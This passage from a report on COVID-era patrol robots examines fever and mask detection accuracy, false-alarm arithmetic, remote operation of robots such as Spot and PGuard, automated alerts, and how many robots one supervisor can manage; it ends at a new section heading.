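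Only 19 people had a fever that high, though. The researchers also tested each cut-off on the same people they had used to choose it, so results would probably be somewhat worse in a new group. About 94 per cent of the volunteers were aged 30 or under, and the Paris results suggest that a mixed crowd would be harder to screen. Zhou and colleagues describe their figures as a likely best case.

The Paris study was closer to ordinary use. Nurses pointed an infrared thermometer at the foreheads of 2,026 emergency patients, 62 of whom had an ear temperature above 38 °C. Sensitivity was 82 per cent and specificity 77 per cent, and only one in ten of the patients flagged as feverish had a fever. Hausfater and colleagues think the same would apply to any device that estimates skin temperature. Zhou's results suggest this is too pessimistic, since the hottest point on the face separated feverish from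 healthy people much better than the forehead did.

Results from other studies vary considerably. Healy, Segal and colleagues (2021) report in *Globally deployed COVID-19 fever screening devices using infrared thermographs* that a meta-analysis of 19 studies found a pooled sensitivity of 82 per cent and a specificity of 92 per cent for thermal cameras. A mass screening of suspected SARS patients in Taiwan, summarised in *Review of the efficacy of infrared thermography for screening infectious diseases*, had a specificity of 99.6 per cent but missed a quarter of the fevers. Most of this research used fixed equipment, and none of these figures comes from a patrolling robot.

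### Tests of devices on sale

During the pandemic, more than 200 companies sold temperature-screening devices, most of them new to the business. Healy and colleagues at IPVM, a member-funded publication that tests surveillance equipment, tested seven devices that had gone on sale in 2020 without FDA review. Two were cameras and five were tablets of the kind that stand at building entrances. The researchers put a heat source behind a hole in a printed picture of a face and raised its temperature from 35 to 40 °C in steps of 0.25 °C.

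One tablet gave readings between 36.5 and 36.8 °C throughout, so it would have cleared anyone with a fever. Another never read above 37.8 °C. All seven devices lowered high readings towards normal, and the researchers conclude that such devices give a widespread false sense of security. The evidence against the two cameras is weaker, because their readings rose by about 0.8 °C for each degree of real increase. Readings from an FDA-cleared thermometer used as a control rose at almost the same rate when it was set to estimate body temperature from skin.

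Some manufacturers may have done this on purpose. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Infrared Fever Detectors Used for COVID-19 Aren't As Accurate As You Think*, companies under pressure to deliver averaged their measurements with a normal 37 °C. This would turn a reading of 39 °C into 38 °C. The device would look steady in a demonstration because healthy people would nearly always get a normal reading.

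Another independent test, *An initial study on the agreement of body temperatures* (Adams, Bucknall and Kouzani, 2021), used three commercial systems to take 107 sets of measurements from people wearing masks at an Australian university. The maker of one system said it could measure 30 people at once. The system's sensor had 400 by 300 pixels, so even if 30 people filled the whole picture, each would get 4,000 pixels, less than a tenth of what Zhou and colleagues used for a single face.

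That system's readings were on average only 0.26 °C away from the mouth thermometer, the smallest gap of the three. But it was the worst at showing who was warmer than whom, with a correlation with mouth temperature of 0.33, against 0.49 for the system installed most closely in line with the ISO report. Adams and colleagues could not measure sensitivity because no participant reported a fever. Even when people were measured one at a time while standing still, their readings varied between two attempts by more than the 0.3 °C accuracy that two of the makers claimed.

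Masks probably made fevers harder to detect. Zhou's images all showed bare faces, and in about a quarter of them the hottest point was around the mouth or nose, which a mask would cover. Glasses cover the next best place to measure, the corners of the eyes.

### Why most fever alarms would be false

Suppose that 10,000 people walk past a robot and 50 of them have a fever. Suppose also that the robot has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, which would be good for a moving machine. These numbers are only illustrative. The robot would flag 80 per cent of the people with a fever, or 40 people, and 5 per cent of the 9,950 without one, or about 498. About 7 per cent of its 538 alarms would be correct.

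The table repeats the sum with measured accuracy figures, still for 50 fevers among 10,000 people.

| Source of the accuracy figures | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 80% | 95% | 40 | 498 | 7% |
| Pooled camera studies, in Healy and colleagues | 81.8% | 92.3% | 41 | 766 | 5% |
| Forehead thermometer, Hausfater and colleagues | 82% | 77% | 41 | 2,289 | 2% |
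| Better camera, fever of 38 °C or more, Zhou and colleagues | 100% | 98% | 50 | 199 | 20% |

Even if a camera matched the best laboratory result, four in five of its alarms would be false, because healthy people greatly outnumber feverish ones. Alarms are more reliable where fever is common. *An Overview of Thermal Infrared Imaging-Based Screenings during Pandemic Emergencies* describes a hospital study in which 42 per cent of a camera's alarms were correct, with a sensitivity of only 70 per cent and a specificity of 92 per cent.

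The FDA expects a second check after every high reading, and false alarms are tolerable if that check is quick. In the illustration, staff would have to stop and measure 538 people to find 40 fevers. Each check brings staff into close contact with a stranger, which the robots were supposed to prevent. Raising the cut-off would reduce false alarms but let more fevers through.

Of the 9,462 people who pass without an alarm, only 10 have a fever, so the robot's all-clear is right 99.9 per cent of the time. This is mostly because fever is rare in the crowd. Clearing everyone without taking any temperatures would be right 99.5 per cent of the time.

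Fever is also an imperfect sign of infection. People can pass on the coronavirus before they have symptoms or without ever having any, which Wnuk-Scardaccione and Bilski consider a critical limit on temperature screening. Others may have taken medicine that lowers a fever. Zhou and colleagues add that people with severe symptoms tend to stay at home, so infected people in public are more likely to have a low fever. If, for example, half the infected people in a park had a fever, a robot that detected 80 per cent of fevers would flag 40 per cent of the infected people. Better cameras could raise that to half at most.

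### Detecting a missing mask

Mask detection needs only an ordinary camera and usually takes two steps. One neural network finds the faces, and a second, the classifier, estimates whether each face has a mask. Developers train the classifier on thousands of pictures of faces labeled "mask" or "no mask". The classifier gives each picture a score between 0 and 1, and a training program repeatedly makes small adjustments to the network's internal numbers to bring the scores closer to the labels. The developers then test the network on new pictures and choose the score at which it should raise an alarm.

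A classifier learns only from its training pictures. If those include no masks pulled down below the nose, nobody can be sure how it will label one. The same is true of scarves and hands in front of the mouth.

Mask detection can work very well on clear pictures. *Vital signs-based healthcare kiosks for screening chronic and infectious diseases*, a review, describes a kiosk called NeelKavach that checked people for masks as they entered a building. Its developers, Khetan and colleagues, tested it on 261 people and measured 99 per cent accuracy, or about three mistakes. Accuracy alone can mislead, however. If only three of the 261 had come without a mask, a program that labelled everyone as masked would also have scored 99 per cent.

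At a kiosk, people stop and face the camera, but a patrol robot sees them from the side or from behind, at different distances and in changing light, while both are moving. Distant faces cover few pixels, movement blurs them, and people in front hide those behind. The robot also has to find a person before it can look for a mask. In the street videos described earlier, the detector missed more than half of the pedestrians. Zhao and colleagues report that Gosuncn's robot and the indoor robots Temi, Aimbot and Cruzr could all check for masks, but give no accuracy for any of them.

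A robot may also photograph the same person many times, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly reports a missing mask in 1 per cent of pictures and the robot takes 20 pictures of someone as it passes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent, assuming the mistakes are independent. The true figure would probably be lower, because the software may misclassify an unusual mask every time or never. The software can avoid most one-off mistakes by waiting until several pictures agree, but it then relies on the tracker to link pictures of the same person, as it does when timing distancing breaches.

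Still, mask alarms are likely to be right much more often than fever alarms, because missing masks are more common. If 500 of 10,000 passers-by have no mask and the robot correctly judges 99 per cent of people with and without masks, it raises 495 true alarms and 95 false ones, so 84 per cent are right. If crowding and movement lower its accuracy to 90 per cent, it raises 450 true alarms and 950 false ones, so only 32 per cent are right. Staff can settle a doubtful mask alarm by looking at the picture, but they can't check a doubtful temperature that way.

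### The position in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026, Wnuk-Scardaccione and Bilski put the sensitivity of thermal cameras for fever at about 60 to 90 per cent and considered them generally less accurate than ear or mouth thermometers. They see promise in using artificial intelligence to read thermal images, for example to detect foot inflammation in people with diabetes. They think the main obstacle to thermal imaging is that clinics still differ in how they prepare patients, set up rooms and choose which part of the body to measure.

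In June 2025 the FDA stopped requiring companies to notify it before selling most clinical electronic thermometers, but it kept the requirement for kiosks, wall-mounted thermometers and wheeled carts with built-in infrared thermometry (*Medical Devices; Exemptions From Premarket Notification*, 2025). A patrol robot with a built-in thermometer would seem to belong with the carts, so before selling it, its maker would have to show that it was substantially equivalent to a device already legally on the market.

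Mask detection has benefited from the same faster software as distancing checks, but even a better classifier cannot detect a missing mask if the camera did not capture the person's face.

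## How did remote operators run patrols in parks and streets?

A remote operator judges the video in person, which avoids many of the errors that software makes. An officer watching video can often see that two people standing close together are a parent and a small child, or that somebody has lowered a mask to drink. But the patrol always depends on the officer's attention and a working radio link.

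### From the robot's camera to the operator and back

Operators drive the patrol robot Spot from an Android tablet with two joysticks, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot User Guide*. One joystick moves the robot forwards, backwards or sideways, and the other turns it. A button brings up live video, mainly from the front cameras, and the operator can switch to the side or rear view. The operator can also touch a place in the picture to send the robot there, although on uneven ground it may stop short or go too far.

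The operator sets only the direction and speed, and software on the robot controls where it steps. Boston Dynamics' *Your Partner in Public Safety*, a presentation on police use of Spot, describes how the robot keeps adjusting for balance, friction and changes in its surroundings as it follows commands.

Collision avoidance also runs on the robot. Five depth cameras detect obstacles up to 4 metres away, and the operator can set how much space the robot leaves around them, from 10 to 50 centimetres. Boston Dynamics' *How Spot Avoids Obstacles* says the system has blind spots at the rear corners and may miss moving objects. According to the user guide, Spot can't predict where a moving object will go and may step on anything lower than 30 centimetres, including people's feet, so the guide advises against walking the robot around moving children or pets.

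One version of the Singapore police's MATAR 3.0 robot had a loudspeaker, a microphone and a camera on a mast that rose to 2 metres. It streamed video to the police command centre, and officers in the dormitory could talk through it to colleagues at the centre. The police also used it to remind residents to keep their distance, Shah reports. A second version carried a drone on a cable, which could rise 30 metres and send its own live video.

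### When the link is slow or fails

Video takes time to reach the operator, and commands take time to reach the robot. Suppose each trip takes half a second and Spot is walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed given in *Confused dogs & safe-distancing humans* (Thet, 2020). If somebody steps onto the path, the robot moves 0.8 metres before the operator sees them and another 0.8 metres before the order to stop arrives, even if the operator reacts instantly. The robot's own collision avoidance doesn't have this delay.

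A tablet connected directly to Spot's Wi-Fi works up to about 50 metres away, and less through walls. Beyond that, the operator needs a shared wireless network, a mesh radio or a mobile connection. Boston Dynamics says choppy video and delayed commands are common on public mobile networks, and engineers at the National Robotarium in Edinburgh built a private 5G network to avoid them. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, used mobile networks and worked on the software instead. Its engineers timed the data from Spot's five cameras so that the video would not overload the connection, according to Computer Weekly's *Why GovTech is building its own robotics stack*.

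A robot also needs a way to notice that its operator has gone. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes how Spot does this:

1. The robot sends the operator's device a number.
2. The device must send back the same number with every binary 1 changed to a 0 and every 0 to a 1.
3. The robot sends a new number, and the exchange repeats.
4. If no correct reply arrives within a set time, the robot no longer allows power to its motors.

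The number changes, so a crashed program that keeps repeating an old message won't normally pass for a live operator. According to the user guide, in ordinary use Spot sits down after three seconds without contact and turns off its motors after eight.

Sitting down is sensible on a flat path, but on a slope or stairs the robot may slide or fall. If the link doesn't return, somebody also has to fetch it. Spot weighs 32 kilograms and, according to the guide, should be lifted by two people. An optional feature makes the robot walk back by itself after it loses contact, but Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service* includes a warning that the robot may travel an unexpected distance without supervision, which can endanger people nearby.

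### Spot in Bishan-Ang Mo Kio Park

On 8 May 2020, Singapore's National Parks Board (NParks) and the government's digital agencies began a two-week trial of Spot in Bishan-Ang Mo Kio Park. The robot covered a 3-kilometre stretch called the River Plains during off-peak hours. An operator controlled it remotely, and at least one NParks officer walked with it. GovTech said Spot's legs would handle rough ground better than wheels and its sensors would detect any person or object within a metre.

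Spot played a recorded message asking visitors to "please stand at least one metre apart". Software used footage from its cameras to estimate how many people were in the park. A GovTech spokesperson said the robot was "not for enforcement" and used its camera only to count people (Wray, 2020, *Robot 'dog' roams Singapore park to encourage social distancing*). GovTech was still working on software to check distances between visitors, according to *Robot reminds visitors of safe distancing measures in Singapore park*.

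The agencies also said that the cameras could not track or recognise specific individuals and that no personal data would be collected. This is plausible, because software can count people without identifying them. But the operator needed a picture clear enough to steer by, and anyone watching it could recognise an acquaintance, so the assurance is best read as describing only the software.

The trial did not fit the manufacturer's instructions well. In its guide, Boston Dynamics describes Spot as suitable for places where only trained people have access, asks everyone to stay at least 2 metres away and lists children on site among the conditions to avoid. Public parks are open to joggers, families and dogs, and Thet reported that Spot confused the dogs. The escort and the off-peak hours were probably partly meant to manage this risk. Thet also noted that Spot walked loudly, which helped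 to warn joggers that it was coming. Boston Dynamics also tells operators not to let Spot repeat a recorded route by itself around other people, which gave the agencies another reason to keep a person at the controls.

Press reports credited GovTech with adding remote control, mapping and some semi-autonomous functions. Boston Dynamics already supplied a tablet for driving the robot, so the remote control GovTech added probably worked over longer distances. According to Computer Weekly, the agency's own software, written in C++, connects to the manufacturer's programming tools and lets a pilot drive Spot from out of sight. Chong Jiayi, an engineer at the agency, said that in places with no signal the robot had "recovered gracefully". To let Spot do more by itself, the team also heavily modified code from the Robot Operating System, a free collection of robot software.

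It is less certain that the operators used this long-distance control in May. Spot returned to the same park in September for a second trial, and The Star's *Singapore's robot dog patrols parks to remind people to wear mask* (2020) listed driving beyond the operator's line of sight among its increased capabilities, along with mask detection and mapping without a laser scanner. The operator may well have been standing in the park during the first trial.

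The second round is the best indication that the agencies found the trial worth continuing. In May, however, NParks had said that it would consider using Spot at peak hours if the trial succeeded, and that it would study sending the robot to other parks. Four months later, Spot was still on trial in the park where it had started. By contrast, the wheeled O-R3 was already working at Bedok Reservoir in the mornings and evenings, when the park was busiest. The Star gives no figures from Spot's first round for staff time saved or for how visitors behaved.

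### PGuard in Tunis

Police in Tunis used a PGuard robot to question people in the street. Tunisia had been under a night curfew since 17 March 2020 and a stricter lockdown since 22 March, according to Dawn's *Tunisia deploys 'robocop' to tackle dreaded pandemic* (2020). When the officer controlling the robot saw somebody in the nearly empty streets, the officer drove it up to them and asked through its loudspeaker why they were out. The person then held an identity card and other papers up to the camera for the officer to check, as BBC's *Coronavirus* (2020) describes.

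The interior ministry published a recording of one such challenge, in which the voice from the robot says, "What are you doing? Show me your ID." In another video, a man stopped by a PGuard explains that he wants to buy cigarettes and is told, "OK buy your tobacco, but be quick and go home." The BBC attributes this reply to the robot. Speakman Cordall attributes it to the operator, which is surely right, because someone had to understand an unexpected excuse and decide whether to accept it. PGuard also played recorded messages telling people to respect the law and stay at home.

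PGuard suited this work better than Spot. It had a top speed of 12 kilometres an hour, four infrared cameras, a 360-degree camera and a battery that lasted up to eight hours, according to Automated Warehouse Online's *Enova Mobile Robots patrolling capital during COVID-19 response*. Spot's battery lasted about 90 minutes. Even so, some Tunisians who saw the ministry's video thought PGuard "moved too slowly" to be effective. Automated Warehouse Online lists a 2G and 3G mobile connection, but the manufacturer's commercial director mentioned 4G. Connection speed matters for checking papers because a slow connection carries less detail and an officer has to read small print on a card.

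The operator could not stop anyone who walked away. By 1 April police had taken 1,031 people into custody over the curfew and another 197 over the lockdown, Speakman Cordall reports, but the figures do not link any of these cases to a robot. Enova Robotics told the BBC that the number of PGuards in use was confidential, so it isn't possible to work out how much of the city they covered.

### Who controlled Shanghai's robot dogs

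The robot dogs that residents filmed in Shanghai in 2022 are harder to trace to an operator. The clearest case is a terrier-sized machine called Preserved Egg, after the Chinese dish, which carried a megaphone on its back. According to the NZ Herald, it walked the streets with messages about staying inside and washing hands. On some nights, when city officials had ordered midnight testing, it also went through apartment building corridors, calling people down for throat swabs. Unique Tokens' *The robot dogs policing Shanghai's strict lockdown* (2022), a repost of the same article, identifies its operator as Wang Yushuo, a young employee of the drone manufacturer DJI.

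One person, Wang, who worked for a private company, controlled this robot, and its messages supported the city's testing orders. It is unclear whether Wang was acting for the city, for DJI or as a volunteer. This evidence does not show that the robot dogs were police machines, as they are commonly described, or that the city government ran them.

The Paper's clip doesn't show whether the robot was remotely operated either. Dawson's *A robot dog issuing COVID-19 safety instructions is roaming the streets* places the robot in the city's Jiading district, but its location doesn't show how it was controlled. A fixed message from a loudspeaker is also poor evidence of remote operation.

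### How common remote operation was

Murphy and colleagues sorted 203 uses of robots by control style. People remotely operated the robots in 105 cases (52 per cent), 74 were automated, and 24 had what the researchers call taskable agency, which often meant semi-autonomous work such as taking a meal to a patient's door. The 203 uses include drones, hospital robots and delivery machines, so these figures are not specific to patrols.

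The researchers argue that much of this remote operation would never become fully automatic, because its purpose was to let a person be present at a distance. A doctor examining a patient by video wants to use their own expertise, hold an unscripted conversation and show compassion. Better software might make the robot easier to drive, but the doctor would still conduct the examination.

This argument applies less well to patrols than it first appears. Murphy and colleagues found remote operation in 17 kinds of job and put nine of them in this class, including remote medical consultations and family visits. (Their conclusion gives the number as seven.) Quarantine enforcement and public announcements are not among the nine. Some robots already made announcements automatically while others relied on remote operators, and the researchers took this as a sign that autonomy was the eventual goal.

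PGuard's patrols are hard to classify this way because an officer had to hear people's excuses and decide whether to accept them, which is the kind of unscripted work that the researchers wanted to leave to people. Spot's patrols in Singapore needed no such judgement, and the main obstacle to automating them was getting the robot to walk safely among the public.

### Did remote control save staff?

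GovTech gave saving staff as one reason for trying out Spot, but remote control almost certainly saved none during the trial. A person driving Spot remotely controls one robot at a time, according to Boston Dynamics' *Resilient Human Machine Teams*, and an NParks officer walked beside it. The patrol therefore took two people, or one if the officer also drove Spot, and one person could have done it on foot.

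The robot didn't cover more ground either. At 1.6 metres per second, it would take about 31 minutes to travel the 3-kilometre stretch, only slightly less than a person walking briskly. A full battery would last for fewer than three trips along it.

It would be unfair to judge the idea by this trial alone, since trials normally need extra supervision and the agencies could have withdrawn the escort later. But even without the escort, each robot would still need its own operator. That person could work indoors and avoid infection, but the patrol would take just as much of their time. To save staff, one person would have to look after several robots, and how many depends on how often each robot needs help.

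The case that robots reduced contact is stronger, though also incomplete. Because Spot played the message, the officer had less reason to approach visitors, but was still in the park among them. In Tunis, officers could check papers from a distance, and the BBC and Dawn mention none walking beside the robot. Other robots moved the human work elsewhere. Lim notes that during the Shanghai lockdown, officials in protective clothing still had to load food onto the wheeled delivery robots. Murphy and colleagues call this sort of work a hidden manpower cost, although they think supervised robots can still save time, reduce fatigue and protect workers from exposure.

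## What did a robot do by itself when it detected a risk?

One person can look after several robots only if software watches the cameras, deals with routine problems and calls for help with the rest.

### From detection to response

A pre-programmed response requires someone to choose a threshold in advance, such as one metre between two people. When a measurement crosses it, the software starts one or more actions from a fixed list, and a person may then take over.

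On 7 September 2020, a robot from the Singaporean company Weston began warning people in the lobby of Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information if they were less than one metre apart, Victoria reports. It could estimate the distances between people even when they were walking in groups, and it also reminded them to wear their masks properly. Engineers had trained its detection software on more than 100,000 images, and it could tell real people from mannequins and pictures of people on posters.

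The lobby robot spoke to the people concerned. Other robots reported to staff, and some did both. A mistaken message to a passer-by bothers only that person, but an alert to staff takes up somebody's attention whether it is right or wrong.

The website of EMSD, a Hong Kong government department, includes suppliers' entries for other robots. The robot in EMSD's *Autopilot Human Temperature Patrol Robot* raises an alarm and keeps a photograph when it detects a high temperature, and it has a voice alarm for missing masks. The robot in EMSD's *Mobile Temperature Measurement Robot*, from the company Neusoft, plays a voice prompt if somebody has a high temperature or no mask, and notifies a manager at a remote terminal, who can step in. Neusoft advertises temperature checks on up to ten people at once, but its description of the trial has one person standing 1.5 metres in front of the robot for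 up to two seconds, which is closer to a checkpoint than a patrol.

A robot can also help refuse entry if the system can keep a door shut or a guard acts on the alarm, so this response suits building entrances better than parks. Another EMSD entry lists access control and identity-card reading alongside temperature and mask alarms. In December 2020 Knightscope added an optional temperature check to its K1, a stationary machine for building entrances, to "identify high-risk individuals" on their way in.

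### Gosuncn's alerts to the authorities

The patrol robots that Gosuncn adapted in early 2020 alerted officials. A high temperature or a missing mask triggered the alert, according to Li. Advantech (2020), the company that supplied the robots' onboard computer, said the alert went to "the relevant authorities". By March 2020 the robots had appeared at airports and shopping malls in Guangzhou, Shanghai, Xi'an and Guiyang.

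Each robot had five high-resolution cameras and a computer powerful enough to run image-recognition software on board. If detection ran on that computer, the robot needed its 5G link only to send the results, so a brief loss of signal would have delayed alerts but not stopped detection.

Li and Advantech do not describe what happened to anyone after an alert. A person walking at a normal pace is more than 80 metres away after a minute, so an alert to a distant control centre achieves little unless an officer is close by. Having an officer nearby was probably easier at an airport, where staff are already at the gates, than on the pavement outside a mall.

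All of these accounts originate with companies that have a commercial interest. SmartCitiesWorld's *How 5G-powered robots are helping China fight coronavirus* repeats Advantech's statement almost word for word, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Xavier in Toa Payoh

The best-documented case came later, in Singapore. On 5 September 2021 the Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX), which develops public safety technology for the government, began a three-week trial in Toa Payoh Central, an area with heavy foot traffic. The trial used two robots, both called Xavier, according to Reuters' *Singapore trials patrol robots to deter bad social behaviour* (2021). The government's environment, transport, food and housing agencies also took part.

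Officers set each robot's route in advance, and the robot followed it, steering around pedestrians and vehicles. Its cameras covered all directions and could work in the dark with infrared and LED lights. It streamed the pictures to video analytics software, which HTX (2021) said would look for five behaviours:

- smoking in prohibited areas
- illegal hawking, or street selling
- improperly parked bicycles within HDB Hub, the housing agency's complex
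- gatherings of more than five people, the pandemic limit at the time
- motorcycles and motorised personal devices on footpaths

Only the limit on gatherings was a pandemic rule. When the software detected any of the five behaviours, it simultaneously alerted the command centre and displayed a message suited to the behaviour on the robot's screen. Staff could then speak through a two-way intercom, play recorded audio or send officers. Staff worked from a dashboard that also showed the robots' battery and communication status, and HTX said they could monitor and control several robots at the same time.

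The screen message appeared without anyone's approval, so a passer-by could see it before any officer had looked at the picture. But Xavier "has no enforcement authority", Rachel Tan of HTX said in Popular Science's *Singapore's new robot cops will focus on small-time crime*. People in the command centre decided whether to take further action.

HTX had trained the software's neural networks partly on pictures from cameras that engineers carried through the same shopping area and partly on computer-generated scenes. Training a system in the place where it will work usually helps it there, but the results may not carry over to other places. HTX's announcement included no accuracy figures, and it didn't define how close together six people had to be, or for how long, to count as a gathering. The software might not distinguish six strangers waiting for a lift from six friends.

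The agencies hoped mainly to save staff. Lily Ling, a director at the food agency, said that watching for illegal hawkers across the island took many officers. Calvin Ng of the transport agency added that Xavier could reveal new trouble spots where officers should concentrate. An alert could help with this even if nobody acted on it that day. Wray (2021) reports in *Robots monitor for 'undesirable behaviour' in Singapore* that others warned of risks to civil liberties.

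### Messages that needed no breach

Some robots played messages without having to detect rule-breaking. O-R3, built by the Singapore company Otsaw, drove around Bedok and Pandan reservoirs playing messages in four languages to anyone on the path. *Robots patrol Singapore parks and streets to enforce social distancing* (Jamieson, 2020) reports that a government spokesman said the authorities would not use the robot for enforcement. *Robot Deployed As Safe Distancing Ambassador At Bedok Reservoir Park* (MS News) describes a video from late April 2020 in which O-R3 draws up beside a man as it urges him to stay home. He may simply have been standing on its route, so the video doesn't show that the software had picked him out.

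In April 2020 Knightscope gave its customers a free software update that let their robots make pandemic announcements. An announcement could start when the robot detected a person, when it reached a set place, at a set time, at random intervals, or when a guard or police officer gave the command. None of these triggers depended on someone breaking a rule, so a robot could tell a person walking alone to stay 6 feet from other people.

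Several of the messages were jokes, such as "Washing our hands is fun! Oh, wait.... I don't have any hands." Another message asked anyone who felt ill to stay out of the building and press a button on the robot's head to speak to a human, so the passer-by, rather than the software, decided when a person should take over. It is unknown how widely police used the announcements. Verdict asked Knightscope how many police agencies had them and where, but had received no reply when it published.

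A message addressed to everybody can't produce a false alarm because it isn't aimed at any one person. But it also gives officials no information about who is breaking the rules, so it can do only part of a patrol's work.

### How this compares with a remote operator

Software can start a message almost as soon as it detects something, while a remote operator has to notice the problem, work out what is happening and reply over a delayed link. Automation doesn't get an officer to the scene any faster, because that depends on where the officer is. A robot already on patrol could save more time in places that officers couldn't enter quickly. HTX's *Counting on Robots in times like these* (2020) makes this argument for the MATAR robots at a Singapore dormitory, where officers had to put on full protective gear before going in.

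Software is also more consistent than a person in that it applies the same threshold throughout a shift and doesn't make exceptions for friends. Its results can still be uneven because cameras pick up some people better than others, as the Maryland tests showed.

Remote operators are much better than software at judging context. The officer in Tunis could accept the cigarette buyer's excuse, but Xavier's software could not weigh one. Some of the behaviours on Xavier's list also depend on facts that a camera image does not show. For example, whether a street seller is breaking the law may depend on whether they have a licence.

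Several designs therefore used software to look for risks and relied on people to speak to the public. The robot in EMSD's *Mobile Patrol Detect Warm Robot Solution*, from a branch of the phone company China Mobile, broadcasts pandemic reminders continuously and raises an alarm when it detects somebody without a mask. A police officer elsewhere can then speak to that person through the robot. The operator still uses some judgement, but the staff time saved depends on how often the robot raises an alarm.

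### How many robots can one person supervise?

Researchers had worked out a way to estimate this long before the pandemic. They call the number of robots that one person can manage the fan-out. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working at its best again. The formula is:

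robots per person = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a patrol robot runs for nine minutes between alerts and each alert takes a supervisor one minute, the supervisor can handle nine other robots during those nine minutes, for a total of ten. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate this total as (interaction time + neglect time) ÷ interaction time, or (1 + 9) ÷ 1 = 10.

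| Time the robot runs alone | Time each alert takes | Robots per person |
|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 1 minute | 10 |
| 4 minutes | 1 minute | 5 |
| 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 3 |
| Almost none | Any | 1 |

The last row is remote operation. Olsen and Goodrich compare it to driving a car, which takes nearly all of the driver's attention.

The formula is still in use. *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a system for supervising drones, used it to choose how many drones to give each pilot. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and about half of those interruptions were take-offs, which took only about five seconds. The other tasks took 38 to 51 seconds, so the formula gives roughly nine to twelve drones per pilot.

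Crandall and colleagues present the result as an upper limit for identical robots that do not depend on one another. A supervisor can reach that limit only if the alerts arrive one at a time, and real alerts can overlap. If each of ten robots needs help for one minute in every ten, at random, at least two will need it at the same moment about 26 per cent of the time. About 35 per cent of the time, none will need help and the supervisor will have nothing to do. These figures are slightly optimistic, because a robot that has to wait needs help for longer.

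*Reverse to Advance* (2026) makes the same point about robots that learn to handle objects. It estimates that ten of them would keep one operator busy for only 9 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on the task, but warns that such averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long they wait. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) measured waits directly, with remote operators who help self-driving vehicles past road works. The more requests the operators received, the longer each request waited on average.

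Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide it into four parts: choosing which robot to deal with next, catching up on its situation, deciding what to do, and giving the command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots to check, and catching up takes longer when their situations differ more. An officer who switches from a robot watching a smoker outside a shop to one watching a group of six beside a lift has to do all four before speaking to anybody.

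### How false alarms use up the saving

In the formula, a false alarm takes as much of the supervisor's time as a true one, because the supervisor has to look at both. Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, objected that the usual version assumes ideal conditions and ignores false alarms. They redefined the metric to include false alarms, using football-playing robots, for which the false alarms came from mistaken interactions between person and robot.

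At the rates in the earlier illustration, a patrol robot that checked 2,000 people for fever in an eight-hour shift would raise about 108 alarms, of which 8 would be correct.

If the robot raised only the correct alarms, the supervisor would get one an hour. At one minute per alarm, the formula would allow sixty robots per person, though nobody could keep track of that many. With the false alarms included, an alarm comes about every four and a half minutes, and the limit falls to four robots.

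One minute is also too short for a fever alarm, because an officer has to walk over with a thermometer. If each visit takes five minutes, a single robot's 108 alarms would take nine hours, which is more than one officer could finish in a shift.

Looking for more behaviours also reduces the number of robots one person can supervise. If each of Xavier's five categories produced one alert every 50 minutes, the robot would send an alert every ten minutes. At one minute per alert, the formula would allow ten robots per person, compared with fifty if Xavier enforced only the pandemic rule. These rates are invented for the example. The trial could not show how many robots one officer can supervise, because it used only two.

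An agency can reduce staff workload by having the robot speak only to the passer-by and send nothing to the command centre. False alarms then take up no staff time, but the public has to put up with them. In the fever example, about a hundred healthy people per shift would be told they might be ill. A mistaken reminder about distancing would be much easier to ignore, so distancing reminders are better suited to running without supervision.

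### Did supervisors check the alerts?

The calculations assume that a supervisor checks every alert properly. A busy supervisor might accept whatever the software reports or, after enough false alarms, stop checking. In the fever example, a supervisor who dismissed every alarm without checking would be right about 93 per cent of the time but would miss every fever.

Nobody appears to have measured what supervisors of patrol robots did. The closest evidence comes from studies of people guiding robots, which suggest that people do not simply leave the robots to work alone. Olsen and Wood first estimated neglect time by letting a robot run until it finished or got stuck. These estimates were too high, because people redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, and many did not trust it to solve small problems by itself. An officer who keeps checking a robot that needs no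 help has less time for the other robots.

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), when supervisors stepped in depended on their expertise and, more strongly, on the situation. Two officers might therefore handle the same alert differently, which reduces the consistency that software is meant to provide.

The dashboard's design also matters. *Attune* (2026), a paper on where robot operators direct their attention, describes remote operators as either watching camera feeds continuously or waiting for alerts. It cites earlier research in which poor interfaces increased people's workload and drew their attention to the wrong things.

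France tested automated alerts on a larger scale around the 2024 Paris Olympics, using software that analysed images from security cameras. The French Senate (Sénat) reported that police, transport operators and the city of Cannes all praised the technology, but it judged the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping or dropping the system. According to Dumortier (2026), in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO*, members of parliament and an official evaluation committee found that the software had not contributed significantly to security at the Games. The praise from users is therefore weak evidence that the alerts were useful. These findings do not show how often staff checked an alert before acting on it.

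Whether anyone checked also affects who is responsible for a mistake. In Tunis an officer chose what the robot said, so a person with a complaint could in principle find out which officer that was. With Xavier, officers set the route, several agencies wanted different behaviours watched, and HTX's engineers built the software that determined when to show a message. The officer at the dashboard might see a wrong message only after the passer-by had read it. Stored video and alerts can help reconstruct such a case, but they show whether an officer checked the alert only if the system also records what the officer did.

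## What was different in hospitals, stations and quarantine buildings?

Most pandemic robots worked indoors. Aymerich-Franch and Ferrer found 122 deployments in hospitals, 22 in nursing homes, 16 in transport, 10 in airports and 10 in hotels. A building is easier for a robot to get around than a park. One organisation also usually runs the whole building, so it can connect the robot to the cameras, network and lifts and require people to pass a check before they come in.

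### How a building changes the design

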